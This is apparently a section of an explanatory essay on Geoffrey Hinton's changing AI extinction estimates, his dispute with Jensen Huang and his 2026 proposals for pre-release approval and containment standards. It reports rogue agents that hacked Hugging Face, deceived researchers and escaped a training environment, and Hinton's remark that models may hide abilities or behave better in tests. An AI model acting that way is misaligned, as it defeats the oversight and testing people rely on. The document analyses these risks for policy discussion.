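| May 2023 | Closer to a coin toss than people might like | None | Disaster | Hern's interview |
| June 2024 | Over 50% on his own view, 10% to 20% after allowing for other experts' | None | Existential threat | Discussion at METR, an AI evaluation group |
| Before December 2024 | 10% | 30 years | AI wiping out humanity, or a catastrophic outcome | Javid's question |
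| 27 December 2024 | 10% to 20% | 30 years | Human extinction | BBC radio, then Milmo |
| October 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Coming decades" | AI wiping out humanity | Constantin, on the dispute with Huang |
| 21 October 2026 | 1% | None in the headline | AI "will destroy us" | El País headline |

In the discussion at METR, Hinton said that he was more pessimistic than 10% to 20%, and that he gave that lower range because other people whose judgement he respected were less worried. This is a sensible way to form an estimate, but it means that the estimate in the Guardian was partly based on other people's opinions.

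The 1% comes from the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview at a science festival in Tenerife. It appeared eight days after the Guardian published Cecco's interview, in which Hinton defended his warnings against the charge that they were unscientific. Without a period and a definition of "destroy us", it would be wrong to report that Hinton had become ten times more optimistic. If the figure covers extinction over 30 years, he had cut his estimate to between a tenth and a twentieth of what it was. If it were a yearly risk, which nothing in the headline suggests, it would add up to 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰), more than he told the BBC.

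In the same headline, he says he is not a "doomer", meaning someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at 20% isn't a doomer by that definition either, so the headline doesn't show which figure he holds.

Milmo ended with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, who disagreed with Hinton. LeCun played down the existential threat and had said that AI could save humanity from extinction. His remark is not a rival estimate of the risk, since AI could prevent some disasters and cause others.

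### Huang's objection and the bus

Cecco's interview of 13 October 2026 included a harsher critic, Jensen Huang. On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September, Huang said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and dismissed the 10% to 20% figure as unscientific. According to Constantin, Hinton told Cecco that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

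Huang's first claim is false as stated. Hinton's 2015 forecast to Devlin about common sense turned out well, but he has also made bad predictions. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, partly because the job involves much more than reading scans. This mistake is a reason to be careful with his dates, and it counts against his confidence about jobs more than against the argument about control.

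The second claim is stronger, and Hinton's bus comparison doesn't really answer it. A bus company could measure a 10% risk by counting journeys and crashes, whereas Hinton takes the figure for granted. But the comparison does show that the decision requires little precision. Most people would also refuse a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so the case for precautions holds even if Hinton's estimate is ten times too high. To defeat it, Huang would have to argue that the risk is tiny or that the drawbacks of precautions outweigh their benefits.

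The bus comparison goes further than Hinton does. A passenger loses little by staying at the bus stop, but Hinton doesn't want people to give up AI. His policy is closer to inspecting the bus and checking the driver with everybody already on board. He said on the podcast covered by Huxiu that AI can't be stopped and is too useful in medicine, science and education to refuse.

Huang doesn't reject all of this. In the same podcast, he told Klein that AI labs should not ship systems they can't control. The two men disagree much more about how likely the worst outcome is than about whether a company should release such systems.

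Cecco related Hinton's remarks to the attack on Hugging Face that July. Hinton said that a few years earlier most people would have laughed off the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other, "and it's all happened". According to Ma, hundreds of agents took part. Their developers had told them to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so some hacking was to be expected. Their cooperation in deceiving the researchers is better evidence for Hinton, because it looks like a subgoal that nobody had assigned. OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added extra safeguards.

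In the interview Hinton also repeated his comparison of AI to aliens, and said people had only a couple of years to adapt. He called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" who understood "almost nothing" about AI, citing Trump's use of the word "superintelligence". IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) led with the dispute over Trump, and put Hinton's warning that companies should not regulate themselves in the line below. An insult is easier to turn into a headline than a proposal for safeguards, and this one may have put off some of the readers Hinton most needed to persuade.

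### From no clear remedy to approval before release

Hinton had no such proposal in 2023. He told Hern that he was not a policy expert, only someone who had suddenly realised that something really bad might happen. He wanted the best AI researchers to think hard about it. The danger he feared most was hard to regulate because nobody knew how to make a more intelligent system safe, so lawmakers had no safety technique to require.

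By December 2024 Hinton wanted governments to act, although he still didn't say exactly how. Milmo reported that Hinton thought the profit motive would not keep people safe, and that only government regulation could "force those big companies to do more research on safety". *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* also includes this remark. Such regulation would at least fund the search for a technique.

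The proposals of autumn 2026 were more concrete. On 16 September Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for US senators, and afterwards told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He told the Atlantic that the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To sell a medicine in the United States, a company can't simply declare it safe; it must run trials and submit the results to the FDA, which can refuse approval. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported in October that Hinton wanted a similar approval system for AI.

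At present, a company can release a model and deal with problems as they appear, leaving it largely to others to show that something is wrong. Under Hinton's proposal, the developer would have to show in advance that the model was safe enough, and independent evaluators would check. Several leading companies had backed calls to slow down development, but Hinton thought that was not enough without outside testing. He compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, because he wanted companies to keep making money from AI that is useful to society.

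Medicines are an imperfect comparison. A drug has a stated use and a dose, and its makers can count how many patients recover, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed list of uses to test. Hinton also told the podcast that an AI model might hide abilities or behave better in tests than in ordinary use, which a drug can't do. An approval system could then pass the most dangerous models, because those would be the best at looking safe. It would still catch failures caused by carelessness, which may well be more common.

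A second gap is that a rule about release applies too late to prevent accidents during training or testing. Hinton pointed out that a model does nothing while it is just a file, and that the risk begins when a company runs it to test it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a supposedly secure training environment.

On 13 October, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter about this earlier stage. They called for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. Such a standard could specify how isolated a test system must be from the internet and who must be told about an escape. This would be difficult to set up because countries would have to let outsiders see inside their most valuable companies.

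Hinton's sense of urgency comes partly from the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, as better models help to build still better ones. In late September he co-wrote a paper on what might happen if AI automated AI research. His co-authors included Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Huxiu notes that the paper calls the evidence preliminary and lists possible bottlenecks, including computing power and data. When Hinton said on the podcast that there might be only one or two years left, he meant the time to prepare safeguards, not the time until extinction.

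The podcast's host, Nayeema Raza, asked why AI could not regulate AI. Hinton was happy for one system to help test another, but he did not want AI to decide which risks society should accept. In the long run, he hopes AI will treat human well-being as a goal of its own. This would make its relationship with people more like that of a mother and baby, the one case he knows of in which the weaker party has control.

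### Booth's interview and an AI Chernobyl

Hinton's interview with Booth appeared on 3 November 2026. He said of AI that humanity might have been "better off never developing it", though he also thought there was still time. TechRadar took the headline *It might be that we would have been better off* from this remark. The interview covered independent checks on models before release, binding rules and international cooperation, according to *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. It also covered mass unemployment and inequality. Hinton feared "a huge gap between rich and poor" and a society torn apart.

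"Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton said, meaning an accident, not necessarily a nuclear one, bad enough to make governments pay attention. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, describes the scenario as an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a massive brownout (a drop in the power supply) and takes down electricity grids or the world's financial system for some time. Hinton thought people could recover from such an event, unlike the extinction he has given odds for.

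The incident he had in mind could be loss of control or misuse, since the AI might act alone or on the orders of criminals or a hostile state. The recent attacks by rogue agents, which he cited to Booth, more directly support the possibility of loss of control, because they show that agents can break into company and government systems without orders. But switching off a power grid for days is much harder than tampering with a computer network. Anyone can check the forecast at the end of 2027, unlike the 10% to 20% estimate.

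Hinton's hope that a disaster would lead to regulation has a precedent. By September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments had agreed a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects might cross borders. It resembles the record of containment failures that Hinton and the other scientists had requested three weeks before Booth's interview appeared. But by 1986 an international nuclear energy agency had existed for almost 30 years and could draft the convention quickly. AI has no equivalent agency, so if governments waited for an accident, they would have to set one up during the emergency.
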